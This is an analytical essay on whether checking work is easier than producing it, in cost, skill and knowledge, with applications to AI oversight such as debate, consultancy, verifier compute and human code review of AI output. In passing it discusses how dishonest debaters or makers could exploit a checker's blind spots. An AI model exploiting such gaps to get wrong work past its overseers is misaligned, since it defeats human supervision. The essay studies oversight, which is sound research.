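# Three senses in which checking work can be easier than doing it: cost, skill and knowledge

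## What does it mean to say that checking is easier than doing?

People commonly think that judging a piece of work is easier than producing it. A referee spends hours on a paper that took months to write, and a buyer can find fault with a house that she could never have built. The *maker* is the party that produces the work, which might be an answer, a proof, a program or a plan. Machine-learning papers usually call the maker the generator. The *checker*, or verifier, decides whether the work is acceptable. Either can be a person or an AI system.

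The claim matters to AI oversight because people train some AI systems by judging their outputs. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, sort tasks by what a human supervisor can contribute. A person can demonstrate how to pick up a block with a robotic gripper, and the system learns by imitation. Nobody can demonstrate a backflip for a robot whose controls no human finds natural, but people can watch its attempts and say which was better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such judgments to reward the system during training. So if checking is easier than making, people can train and supervise systems on work that they could not do themselves. If it is not, annotators who cannot tell true outputs from false ones end up rewarding a model for sounding truthful, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) warn in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*.

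Leike, Krueger and colleagues made an early and explicit statement of the claim in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). They propose learning a reward function from a user's feedback and then training an agent to score well on it. The proposal rests on two assumptions. The first is that a system can learn the user's intentions accurately enough. The second is that, for many of the tasks people want solved, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". If that is true, users can train agents to solve tasks they could not solve themselves, and those agents can then help them evaluate work on even harder tasks.

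Leike and colleagues do not define "easier" precisely. They write that it could refer to the amount of labour, effort or number of insights required, or to something like the formal notions of difficulty in computational complexity theory, which measure the resources a computation uses. Labour and computation are resources to be used, but a person may be unable to reach an insight however long they work. The list does not cover information available only to whoever did the work.

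They also name an exception for tasks with very few possible outcomes, such as yes-or-no questions. Someone who can reliably tell whether "yes" is the right answer can already answer the question, so checking is no easier than answering. They add that the assumption holds again once the user also asks for an explanation, because evaluating an explanation is typically easier than producing one. They give no argument for this claim, which is plausible for a mathematical proof but much less obvious for a forecast, where a good-sounding explanation can accompany either answer.

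### Cost, skill and knowledge

Checking is easier in *cost* when it takes less time, labour or computation than making. For example, solving a Sudoku requires trying many candidates against the constraints, while checking a filled-in grid only requires looking for repeated digits in each of the nine rows, columns and boxes and confirming that the printed clues are still in place. Both jobs use the same rules and grid, and anyone who can do the check could, with enough patience, also solve the puzzle by trial and error.

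Checking is easier in *skill* when it takes less expertise than doing. A dinner guest who cannot cook can still tell that the soup is too salty. The observation is at least as old as Aristotle's *Politics*, where the householder judges a house better than its builder, the steersman judges a tiller better than the carpenter who made it, and the host judges a feast better than the cook. Aristotle limits the point to arts whose products outsiders understand. His steersman also has a skill of his own, different from the carpenter's, so a gap in skill does not mean that anyone can check. The dinner guest can judge the taste of the meal but can tell little about whether the kitchen kept the chicken cold.

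Checking is easier in *knowledge* when it takes less information about the particular case. Somebody who has forgotten the combination of a safe can still test a proposed one by turning the dial. Checking a signature, however, takes more information than writing it. A bank clerk needs a specimen of the customer's signature to authenticate a new one, whereas the customer can sign without looking anything up. Without the specimen, neither extra time nor training in handwriting analysis will help the clerk. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, an essay defending OpenAI's strategy for alignment research, lists signatures among the tasks for which evaluation is generally not easier than generation.

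Real cases often mix the senses. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on why some tasks suit AI training better than others, gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write but which any layperson can quickly check is working. Checking the site takes both less time and less expertise than writing it. The essay also gives the example of a competition mathematics problem that is trivial to check with the answer key. The information in the key makes the check quick and lets someone who knows no mathematics do it.

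People who work on these questions have started to object to treating hard-to-verify tasks as one category. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* argues that "hard-to-verify" is no more a single natural kind than "not a raven" is a kind of bird. A reader commented that some of these tasks are merely expensive to verify, and expects AI to automate them much sooner than the rest. If the reader is right, failing to distinguish the senses produces bad forecasts as well as bad arguments.

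### A notation for gaps

A little notation makes the definitions exact. It is home-made, and none of the works cited uses it.

Let *a* be an accuracy, such as 95 per cent. A check succeeds at accuracy *a* if the checker has enough cost *c* (time, labour or computation to spend), enough skill *s* and enough knowledge *k* to give the right verdict that often. Write C_check(a; s, k) for the least cost at which someone with skill *s* and knowledge *k* can do so. Write C_make(a; s, k) for the least cost at which the same person could produce correct work that often. The task has a *gap in cost* when

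C_check(a; s, k) < C_make(a; s, k).

There is a *gap in skill* when S_check(a; c, k) < S_make(a; c, k), where S_check and S_make are the minimum skill needed to check and to make *a* with budget *c* and knowledge *k*. There is a *gap in knowledge* when K_check(a; c, s) < K_make(a; c, s), where K_check and K_make are the minimum knowledge needed with budget *c* and skill *s*. A gap is reversed when its inequality points the other way, as the knowledge inequality does for the signature.

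The "<" is partly shorthand, because only cost is roughly a number. Skills differ in kind, as the steersman and the carpenter illustrate. Knowledge is a collection of facts, so "needs less knowledge" has a clear meaning only when the facts needed for checking are only some of the facts needed for making.

The semicolons matter, because they hold the other two resources fixed. Give the dinner guest the whole evening and the chef's own recipe, and the meal will still not come out right. For a person of that skill C_make is infinite, while C_check is a few minutes. (With a few years to spare the guest could learn to cook, but then *s* has changed.)

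The stated accuracy matters just as much. A checker who judges Sudoku grids by tossing a coin is right half the time with almost no effort, but nobody can fill in half of all grids correctly that way. At *a* = 50 per cent, checking is therefore far easier than doing, but this advantage is worthless. A single accuracy figure also hides the direction of the errors. The most dangerous error for oversight is *false acceptance*, when a checker approves work that is wrong. If one item in twenty is wrong, a checker who approves everything is right 95 per cent of the time but catches none of the errors.

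### Gap, asymmetry and shortfall

A *gap* is a fact about the task, that checking needs less than making. Two similar-sounding statements are about the parties. An *asymmetry* means that the checker has less than the maker, and it is an *information asymmetry* when the maker has information about the case that the checker lacks. A *shortfall* means that the checker has less than checking needs. The table shows four cases for skill, on an invented scale from 0 to 10, with time and knowledge fixed.

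| Case | Making needs | Checking needs | Maker has | Checker has | Gap? | Asymmetry? | Shortfall? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dinner guest judging a chef's soup | 8 | 2 | 9 | 3 | yes | yes | no |
| Patient judging a surgeon's plan | 8 | 6 | 9 | 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Clerk re-adding a colleague's column of figures | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | no | no | no |
| Editor checking a columnist's medical claims | 3 | 7 | 4 | 6 | reversed | no | yes |

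The patient fails at checking the plan, although checking it takes less skill than drawing it up. The editor also fails, although she is more skilled than the columnist. The guest succeeds despite being far less skilled than the chef, and the clerk succeeds even though checking is no easier than doing the work in the clerk's case.

When the checker is honest and people act on the verdict, oversight fails only through a shortfall, meaning that the checker lacks something the check requires. A gap between the difficulty of doing the work and that of checking it makes a shortfall less likely, but the size of the gap does not determine whether there is one. An asymmetry between maker and checker does harm only when it causes a shortfall. The maker may know a great deal about a case that has no bearing on the verdict, or the checker may lack the one fact needed to reach it. Irving and colleagues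 give an example of the second situation, in which two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin.

Checkers do not always notice that they lack something they need. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) examines the plan to hand alignment research itself to AI agents. It argues that much of this research consists of tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, so errors would get through even if no agent tried to sabotage the work. If that is right, the reviewers lack skill, and giving them more time would not obviously help.

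### Where skill ends and knowledge begins

Writers on oversight often name skill and knowledge together. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes an experimental design in which non-experts "missing some crucial skills or knowledge" try to get reliable answers out of a more capable model. The pairing is harmless there, but it hides the fact that the two gaps need different remedies. A checker who lacks skill in chemistry can take a course or hand the task to a chemist. If the verdict depends on the contents of a sealed file, somebody has to open the file, and being a chemist doesn't help.

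Skill here includes any expertise that a person could learn from public sources without access to the case at hand, such as textbook chemistry. Knowledge means information about the particular case, such as the contents of a sealed file, a secret key, or how the maker went about the work. This departs from ordinary usage, in which a chemist "knows" chemistry.

The division has a precedent in economics. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, separates scientific knowledge, which concerns general rules, from knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A group of well-chosen experts may have the scientific kind, but learning more science would not give them the advantage of a shipper who knows which steamer is about to sail half empty. The match is imperfect because Hayek's second kind also includes what people learn on the job after their theoretical training,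 and some of that would count here as skill.

Under this definition, some of what people call the superior knowledge of AI systems is skill. Michael and colleagues observe that language models can draw on far more information from their training data than any individual supervisor knows. To the extent that those data are public and general, the supervisor could in principle learn the same things, so the asymmetry is one of skill. But a supervisor cannot learn what a system did during a run that nobody recorded, so that asymmetry is one of knowledge. Some cases fall in between. A general result that appears in one obscure journal article counts as skill because it is publicly learnable, but a checker who does not know the article exists is hardly better off than one who needs a file they cannot open.

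### Scalable oversight, debate and consultancy

*Scalable oversight* is the name for methods meant to keep supervision accurate when AI output is too plentiful or too difficult for unaided people to judge. It covers both a shortage of time and a shortage of expertise, and these concerns come from different periods. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a designer who can evaluate the objective, but only by a method that is too expensive to use often. Its example is an office-cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but put aside a stray phone. The robot could check by asking people whether they have lost anything, but it could ask only occasionally. By 2022 Bowman and colleagues were defining the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the relevant skills, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate,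 but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) refers to systems more intelligent than humans. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) includes both concerns, asking whether an overseer can evaluate a more capable system while using "substantially fewer resources".

Irving and colleagues proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue before a judge, who picks the answer to accept. The hope is that each debater will point out flaws in the other's case that the judge would miss alone.

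In *consultancy*, the comparison procedure, one AI system argues for one answer, and the judge questions it before deciding. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a worst-case version of RLHF and made the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also ran an "open" version, in which the consultant chooses its side. Of the two procedures, consultancy is closer to ordinary use. Someone who reads one model's answer, asks a few questions and decides whether to accept it is in the position of a consultancy judge, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, except that nobody has told them how often the model argues for something false.

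## When does checking take less time or computation?

### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

Suppose someone hands over three n × n tables of numbers, A, B and C, and claims that C is the matrix product AB. The obvious check is to multiply A by B again and compare. By the schoolbook method that takes n³ multiplications, or a billion for n = 1,000. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much cheaper check:

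1. Pick a random column *r* of n zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by *r*, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by *r*.
4. If the two resulting columns differ, reject C. If they agree, repeat with a fresh *r*, and accept after enough agreements.

Multiplying a matrix by a single column takes n² multiplications, so one round takes 3n², or three million here. Twenty rounds take 60 million, about a seventeenth of the billion.

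A correct C always passes, because A(B*r*) and C*r* are then the same column. If C is wrong, the difference D = AB − C has a nonzero entry in some row i and column j. The i-th entry of D*r* is that nonzero entry times r_j, plus terms that don't involve r_j. Whatever those terms add up to, at most one of the two possible values of r_j can make the total zero. Each round therefore misses the error with probability at most 1/2, and twenty independent rounds all miss it with probability at most 1/2²⁰, just under one in a million, even if only one entry of C is wrong. The same 6 × 10⁷ multiplications are enough to recompute only 60,000 of the million entries individually, and that check would miss a single wrong entry 94 per cent of the time.

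How much computation checking saves depends on the size of the problem. Twenty rounds of checking take 60n² operations and schoolbook multiplication takes n³, so redoing the work takes less computation when n is below 60. Faster multiplication methods also narrow the gap, though none runs in n² time.

The saving is entirely in cost. The checker has to read all three matrices, whereas the maker needed only A and B, so checking takes no less knowledge than making. (The checker should also draw *r* after receiving C, since a maker who knew *r* in advance could construct a wrong C that passes.)

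Some AI output also takes little time or computation to check. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) tests the mathematical models that a language model writes for problems such as scheduling, by running a solver on altered versions of each one. On its benchmarks, a set of tests takes 25 solver runs and 0.014 seconds on one processor core, about a thousandth of what it takes to generate the mathematical model. But the tests check for signs of error, so a model can pass them all and still be wrong.

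### Work that costs more to check than to make

The alignment researcher John Wentworth objects to generalising from cases like these. His post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* traces the intuition that checking is easier to people who have thought a lot about NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Saying that checking is easier than solving within NP amounts to saying that it is easier for problems where checking is easy. His counterexample is writing a program that halts, or eventually stops running. Anybody can write one, but Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

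Commenters dispute what Wentworth's example shows. One compares asking for a halting program to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments, but the customer can ask for a taller one. Likewise, someone who receives a program whose halting depends on a deep question about arithmetic can send it back. Another commenter thinks the maker in the example has left out half the work, since a claim that a program halts should come with a proof, and the checker can reject any proof that is too hard to follow. A third points out that the easiest halting programs to write are also easy to recognise, for instance because they contain no loops or recursive calls.

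These replies are right about ordinary delegation, where the customer sets the terms. But following them means rejecting correct work along with incorrect work. That is a minor problem if the maker can easily produce a clearer version, but a serious one if the only good solutions are hard to follow. Wentworth answers that a maker may be looking for cases that fool the checker, and then the dangerous submissions will not look borderline.

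One commenter offers what they consider a better example. Anyone with a list of primes can multiply two large ones to make a semiprime, which is a product of two primes. To confirm that a given number is a semiprime, the checker would have to factor it, which can be very hard. A single large number is enough to show this, so the example doesn't depend on having to handle every possible input. It does mix computation with knowledge, since the maker knows the factors. If the maker shares them, the checker only has to multiply them and test that each is prime, which computers can do quickly.

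When the maker and checker have the same skill and knowledge, checking can take much more time or computation than making only if the task has many acceptable outputs. If there is only one right answer, as with a matrix product, the checker can solve the problem from scratch and compare, which takes at most slightly more time or computation than making. If many outputs are acceptable, the maker can pick whichever is easiest to produce, but the checker has to check whichever one is submitted.

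Checking an essay can take longer than writing it. A writer can put a date, a statistic and a causal claim in one sentence in under a minute, and a fact-checker may spend an hour finding out whether they are true. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* also lists fact-checking an essay as an example. Ma (2026) explains in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* why the same happens with scientific papers. An author starts with something like a graph of claims, evidence and assumptions, and flattens it into prose. A reviewer then has to identify the claims, find the evidence for each, guess the unstated assumptions and check whether the evidence supports the claims. Every later reader who wants to check the paper has to repeat this work. Ma proposes that authors publish the graph alongside the paper, so that reviewers and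 readers don't each have to reconstruct it.

Whether the essay is a true reversal depends on what counts as making it. C_make includes only *correct* work, and writing a reliably true essay takes research. A careful writer has already looked up the date and the statistic, so a fact-checker with good references may need less time than the writer did. The reversal is clear when the essay only has to be *plausible*, since checking it then takes longer than writing it. Ma argues that the difference used to matter less because even a plausible paper took expertise and months of labour, which limited the number of bad ones. AI has made plausible papers quick to produce but not much quicker to check.

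### Judging a million-step computation from 23 bits

One reply to Wentworth is directly relevant to oversight. The commenter writes that it is extremely hard to tell whether a piece of code has a security hole, but quite easy to confirm a hole that somebody has pointed out. Another reader answers that confirming individual holes never establishes that none are left.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, give some evidence that pointing to a specific alleged error makes checking easier. They gave a language model solutions to research-level mathematics problems and measured how well its verdicts separated good from bad, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.68 when judging whole solutions and 0.90 when judging whether one specific alleged error was real and serious. The two scores are for different sets of items,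 so the difference between them is only a rough guide to how much pointing to an error helps.

In debate, the opposing debater shows the judge where to look. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little the judge then needs to read. Its measure, *Debate Query Complexity*, is the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect, across the debate and the input, to reach the right verdict whatever the dishonest debater does.

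Their setting is a circuit, a network of s gates that each combine two bits into one by a simple rule such as AND or OR. Everyone knows the layout of the circuit. The dispute is over whether the final gate gives 0 or 1 on a particular input, with Alice arguing for 0 and Bob for 1. The procedure, called cross-examination, runs as follows:

1. Alice writes down the value of every gate, s bits in all.
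2. Bob either accepts her account or names one gate whose value does not follow from the two values feeding into it. If Alice has written 1 at the final gate, he can name that gate instead.
3. The judge reads the gate number that Bob gave, which takes log₂(s) bits.
4. The judge reads Alice's value for that gate and the two values feeding into it, which is three more bits, and applies the gate's rule.
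5. Bob wins if the gate is wrong, or if it is the final gate and Alice's value for it is 1. Otherwise Alice wins.

A two-gate circuit shows why Alice cannot hide a false claim about the output. The first gate takes the AND of the first two input bits, and the second takes the OR of that result and the third bit. On input 1, 1, 0, the true output is 1, but Alice claims 0, so she has to write 0 at the second gate. If she writes the true value, 1, at the first gate, the second gate is wrong, because 1 OR 0 is 1. If she writes 0 at the first gate, the second gate is consistent but the first is wrong, because 1 AND 1 is 1. When the true output is 0, she can write the correct value at every gate, and Bob will find no error.

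For a circuit of 2²⁰ (about a million) gates, the judge reads 20 + 3 = 23 bits, and for a billion gates it reads 33. No procedure of this kind could do much better in general, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that any function that depends on all n bits of its input needs at least log₂(n) queries. If the input has a million bits and the computation to be checked has n³ gates, their formula gives only about 63 queries. They conclude that a million-bit input needs only around 20 however complex the problem is, but that leaves out a constant factor.

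Only the judge saves time or computation. Alice still carries out the entire computation, and Bob has to search it for a mistake. In the theorem, both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds a faulty gate if there is one. If a real opponent misses the faulty gate, the judge accepts a false answer.

The judge must also be able to assess whichever single step Bob names. Assessing an AND gate is trivial, but assessing an inference in tax law or organic chemistry may take an expert. The judge must also have access to the input, because 23 queries do not help if the judge cannot read the bit on which the disputed gate depends. The theorem therefore bounds the judge's computation but assumes the necessary skill and knowledge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* similarly describes the wider theory as largely a study of what a judge can verify with fewer computational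 resources than the debaters.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) examines how much computation Bob needs. It starts from the *obfuscated arguments problem*, in which a debater with limited computing power can sometimes build a false argument that an equally powerful opponent cannot refute with a reasonable amount of computation. In the paper's protocol, Alice splits her claim into sub-claims, and Bob either picks one to pursue or objects that her case depends too delicately on every sub-claim being right.

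Suppose that a claim is true if most of the published papers on it are sound and support it, and that Alice says two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she cited. Bob then has at least a one-in-four chance of catching her by checking one of her papers at random. If she had cited only 50 papers out of 99, a single misreported one could make her wrong about the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol lets Bob win by showing that so few errors could overturn her claim.

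Li and colleagues write ρ for the inverse of Bob's chance of picking a false sub-claim, so ρ is 4 here. For an argument d levels deep, he needs on the order of ρ^d attempts, times a factor that grows slowly with the size of the problem. At five levels, ρ^d is 1,024, while a full search with 99 sub-claims at each level would cover about 9.5 billion possibilities. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better while treating human judgement as a black box that debaters can consult but not analyse, so the computation Bob needs still grows exponentially with the depth of the argument.

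### What a make-and-check loop costs

A maker often produces many attempts, and the checker keeps the ones that pass. Let *g* be the time or computation needed to make one attempt and *c* the amount needed to check it. Let *p* be the share of attempts that are correct, *t* the probability that the checker accepts a correct one (true acceptance), and *f* the probability that it accepts a wrong one (false acceptance).

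Of all attempts, a share *pt* are correct and accepted, and a share (1 − *p*)*f* are wrong and accepted. The checker therefore accepts *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f* of them, and getting one acceptance takes the inverse of that number of attempts on average. Since each attempt costs *g* + *c*,

cost per accepted item = (*g* + *c*) / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

wrong share of accepted items = (1 − *p*)*f* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

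Suppose a maker is right one time in five, and a checker accepts 95 per cent of correct work and 10 per cent of wrong work. Checking an attempt takes a tenth as much time or computation as making it. The checker accepts 0.19 + 0.08 = 0.27 of all attempts, so each accepted item takes about 4.1 times as much as making one attempt (1.1/0.27). About 30 per cent of accepted items are wrong (0.08/0.27). The table varies these invented numbers, with *g* = 1 throughout.

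| Case | p | t | f | c | Cost per accepted item | Wrong share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.1 | 30% |
| Free check | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0 | 3.7 | 30% |
| Careful check, as costly as making | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 1 | 10.1 | 4% |
| Accepts only what is obviously right | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 18.1 | 1% |
| Harder task, same checker | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 9.4 | 84% |

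If the check took no time or computation, the total would fall by about 9 per cent, but reliability would not improve. A check that takes as much time or computation as the work can be worthwhile if it catches more errors. The fourth row shows the commenters' "try again" policy, which lets very few errors through but throws away most of the good work. The last row matters most for oversight. The checker is no worse than before, but correct answers are rare on this task, so most of the answers it accepts are wrong.

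The formulas assume that attempts are independent and that *t* and *f* stay fixed. A maker who learns which errors the checker misses would raise *f*.

Nie and colleagues apply a version of this calculation to a pipeline where AI systems write solutions, an AI checker filters them and human experts review the rest. Their formula gives the number of human reviews per valid solution kept, which in the notation here is (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*) / *pt*. In the starting case it is 1.4. They required the AI checker to keep 95 per cent of valid solutions and measured how many invalid ones it rejected. On a set of competition problems, polling the same model repeatedly rejected 38 per cent of the invalid solutions. Having the model first propose specific errors and then assess each one rejected 70 per cent, and further training raised this to 90 per cent. If 2 per cent of the candidates were valid, an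 illustrative figure, an expert would have to read about 33 solutions for each valid one with repeated polling, 16 with the second method and 6 after the further training.

### How much computation model verifiers use

The loop above assumed that a check takes a tenth as much time or computation as the work. Language models that check by writing out their reasoning can use far more. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, had a model write S solutions to a problem and check each one V times. They count the total computation as S(1 + λV), where λ is the length of one verification relative to one solution. For verifiers with special training, they set λ to 2 because the verifications in the training examples tended to be longer than the solutions. One check then takes twice as much computation as one solution, and the 32 checks per solution in their main comparison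 take 64 times as much.

They compared this with majority voting, in which the model writes many solutions, checks none of them and gives the most common final answer. The verifier matched voting with a quarter as many solutions, but it needed 8 times as much total computation to match voting and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8 per cent. With QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, the verifier needed 4 times as much computation to match voting and 16 times as much for a gain of 2.5 per cent.

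Checking helped more on hard problems. On a set of advanced competition questions, the verifier almost doubled the success rate of voting, though with 256 times the computation. These models are small by current standards, and the multiples probably do not carry over to newer ones. Training alone cut the computation a verifier needed by up to a factor of 16. Voting is also an alternative only when separate attempts can arrive at the same short answer, which excludes tasks such as writing essays.

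Other designs need much less computation. A discriminative verifier outputs a score without writing any reasoning. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) notes that it needs one pass through the network per candidate, whereas generating N candidates and checking each M times by written reasoning takes N(1 + M) long pieces of text. Singhi and colleagues report that discriminative verifiers have fallen out of favour because they are hard to train and tend to perform worse. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) estimates that when the verifier is small compared with the generator, in one case with only 19 million parameters, it can save more computation by reducing the text the generator writes than it uses itself. The estimate is based on model sizes and text lengths, not measured computing time.

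### What happened to code review when output tripled

The best recent evidence on how much time human checking takes comes from a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal of doubling engineers' output with AI in June 2025. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. It measured output in pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a developer submits for review before they go into the shared code.

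By April 2026 the number of pull requests was 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of people reviewing had grown only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The company kept up mostly by having people check less:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

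Multiplying the number of pull requests by the share that received a written human comment suggests that reviews with comments rose by about two thirds in total, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. People's capacity for careful checking therefore hardly changed. He and colleagues also compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer to get from first human review to acceptance.

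AI lowered the human labour in *g*, and the company lowered the human labour in *c* by looking less closely. It is much harder to tell what happened to *f*. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and fixes did not follow AI-written code unusually often. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that these measures miss defects that nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new code repositories.

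## When can a checker judge work beyond their own skill?

The code reviewers at that company could have written the code themselves but lacked the time. People who oversee very capable AI systems may be in the harder position of being unable to do the work even with unlimited time.

### Seeing the result, following the argument, judging the maker

A checker can sometimes judge work by its result. Someone who knows no engineering can see that a bridge stands. But the checker still needs enough skill to recognise success and know what it includes. A bridge that stands on a calm day may fail in a flood, and an onlooker who has never heard of metal fatigue won't look for cracks. A good result may also have nothing to do with the work. A patient who recovers after taking a medicine might have recovered anyway, so judging the medicine requires a comparison with untreated patients. Finally, the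 result is usually known only after people have relied on the work, when it may be too late to prevent harm.

A checker who cannot wait for the result can follow an argument that the maker supplies. Following a proof takes less skill than finding it, because the checker doesn't have to think of the next step. But the checker must still understand each step and notice if one is invalid. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw.

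A checker who cannot follow the argument can still judge the maker by track record, credentials or the agreement of other experts. This may take no skill in the field, only the ability to weigh evidence about people. But it does not assess the particular piece of work, so a patient who accepts every plan from a surgeon with a good record will also accept that surgeon's bad plans.

### Goldman's novice and two experts

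Judging the maker gets harder when two apparent experts disagree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a novice can choose between them with good reason while remaining a novice. He assumes that time, cost or ability keeps the novice from learning the field before having to decide. He lists five kinds of evidence that the novice might use:

1. the arguments that the two experts give for their own views and against each other's;
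2. the agreement of other experts with one side;
3. appraisals of the two by people qualified to assess them, including degrees and other credentials;
4. the experts' interests and biases;
5. their track records.

Much of what an expert argues is *esoteric*, in Goldman's term, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether it is true. The novice is also badly placed to judge how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion, but can still draw an indirect inference. If one expert has a rebuttal to every point and the other never does, the novice can take this as a sign that the first knows more, without being able to assess any of the rebuttals. Goldman calls this sign inconclusive and warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. A smooth answer from a language model is an even weaker sign of knowledge, because language models write fluently about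 almost anything.

Counting the experts on each side can also mislead. Suppose that an expert endorses a claim 80 per cent of the time if it is true and 20 per cent of the time if it is false. Her endorsement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.8/0.2 = 4. A second expert who is just as reliable and reaches her view independently multiplies them by 4 again, for a total of 16. But if the second person repeats whatever the first one believes, he would have agreed either way. His agreement multiplies the odds by 1, and the total stays at 4. In general, a second endorsement adds something only if

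P(second agrees | first endorses, claim true) > P(second agrees | first endorses, claim false).

A guru with a thousand such followers therefore counts as one expert. In *When experts disagree*, Coady agrees that deciding by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but disputes Goldman's general principle about opinions that are not independent. The guru and followers do count as one expert if the followers would copy the guru whether or not the guru was right.

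A novice can often get evidence of bias more easily. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader can see why the sponsor matters without knowing any pharmacology. A bias that a whole field shares is much harder for an outsider to detect.

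Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence, but a novice who cannot tell which answers in the field are right seems unable to tell who has been right before. His solution is that a claim only experts can judge at one time may be one that anyone can check later. In his example, ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether there would be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in the street there will be able to look up and see. If someone's predictions of this kind repeatedly come true, a novice can infer that the person has some expertise, without knowing how it works. Luck is an unlikely explanation when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks one medicine out of tens of thousands and the patient gets better.

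People whom novices have tested in this way can train and vouch for others, so a few track records can support trust in many experts. But as Goldman points out, a juror cannot collect the witnesses' track records. Some claims also take too long to become checkable. An engineer who says her dams will survive a thousand-year flood will probably retire before such a flood occurs.

### Not knowing which questions to ask

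Wentworth, who gave the example of the halting program, thinks that in most fields recognising expertise is no easier than having it. He argues that most of the difficulty lies in working out which questions to ask and what to pay attention to, which itself takes expertise. A good hacker, he says, also cares whether other people can understand the code and modify it later, and a non-expert won't think to ask about either, even if they can see whether a particular hack works.

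If he is right, judging work by results and track records takes more skill than it seems to. A buyer can count a builder's houses and see that they are all standing, but may not ask whether any has been through an earthquake.

I think the best reply is that the checker does not have to come up with the question. Heawood refuted Kempe with a map on which Kempe's recolouring method fails. Mathematicians who had missed the flaw for eleven years could then try the method on that map and see it fail. Nie and colleagues' language model likewise did better at assessing a specific alleged error than at judging a whole solution. So checking takes two skills, finding the right question and assessing the answer, and Wentworth's objection mainly concerns the first.

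The reply works only if someone with the skill to find the question also has a reason to raise it. If only the maker has that skill, the checker hears only the questions the maker chooses to raise, which is why debate adds an opponent. The checker also has to decide how much each question matters. A house buyer, for example, can confirm the surveyor's report that the cellar is damp and still not know whether that is a reason not to buy.

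### How well do people answer questions outside their field?

GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions that Rein and colleagues published in 2023, shows how little general scientific training and web access can help someone outside their field. Steel.dev, a site that tracks AI benchmarks, describes it as 448 questions that experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be "Google-proof". Rein and colleagues had experts try questions from one another's fields, so a physicist might get a chemistry question, with unrestricted web access and more than half an hour per question.

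According to Steel.dev, experts in the relevant field answered 65 per cent of the questions correctly, or 74 per cent after discounting mistakes they later identified. Non-experts got 34 per cent, and guessing would give 25 per cent because each question has four options. So on some questions, people with time, web access and doctorate-level training in another science do little better than guessing. The result does not show how non-experts do on typical scientific questions, because the question writers tried to write questions that outsiders would get wrong.

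GPQA measures how well people answer questions rather than how well they check answers, but with only four options the two skills are closely linked, for the reason Leike and colleagues gave about yes-or-no questions. A simple model gives a rough idea of how well the participants could have checked. Suppose someone judges each option separately, is equally likely to misjudge a right option and a wrong one, and picks at random among the options they accept, or among all four if they accept none. The non-experts' score of 34 per cent then corresponds to judging about 59 per cent of options correctly, compared with 50 per cent by tossing a coin. The experts' score of 65 per cent corresponds to about 82 per cent. A non-expert who spent the whole half hour on a single option might do somewhat better than 59 per cent.

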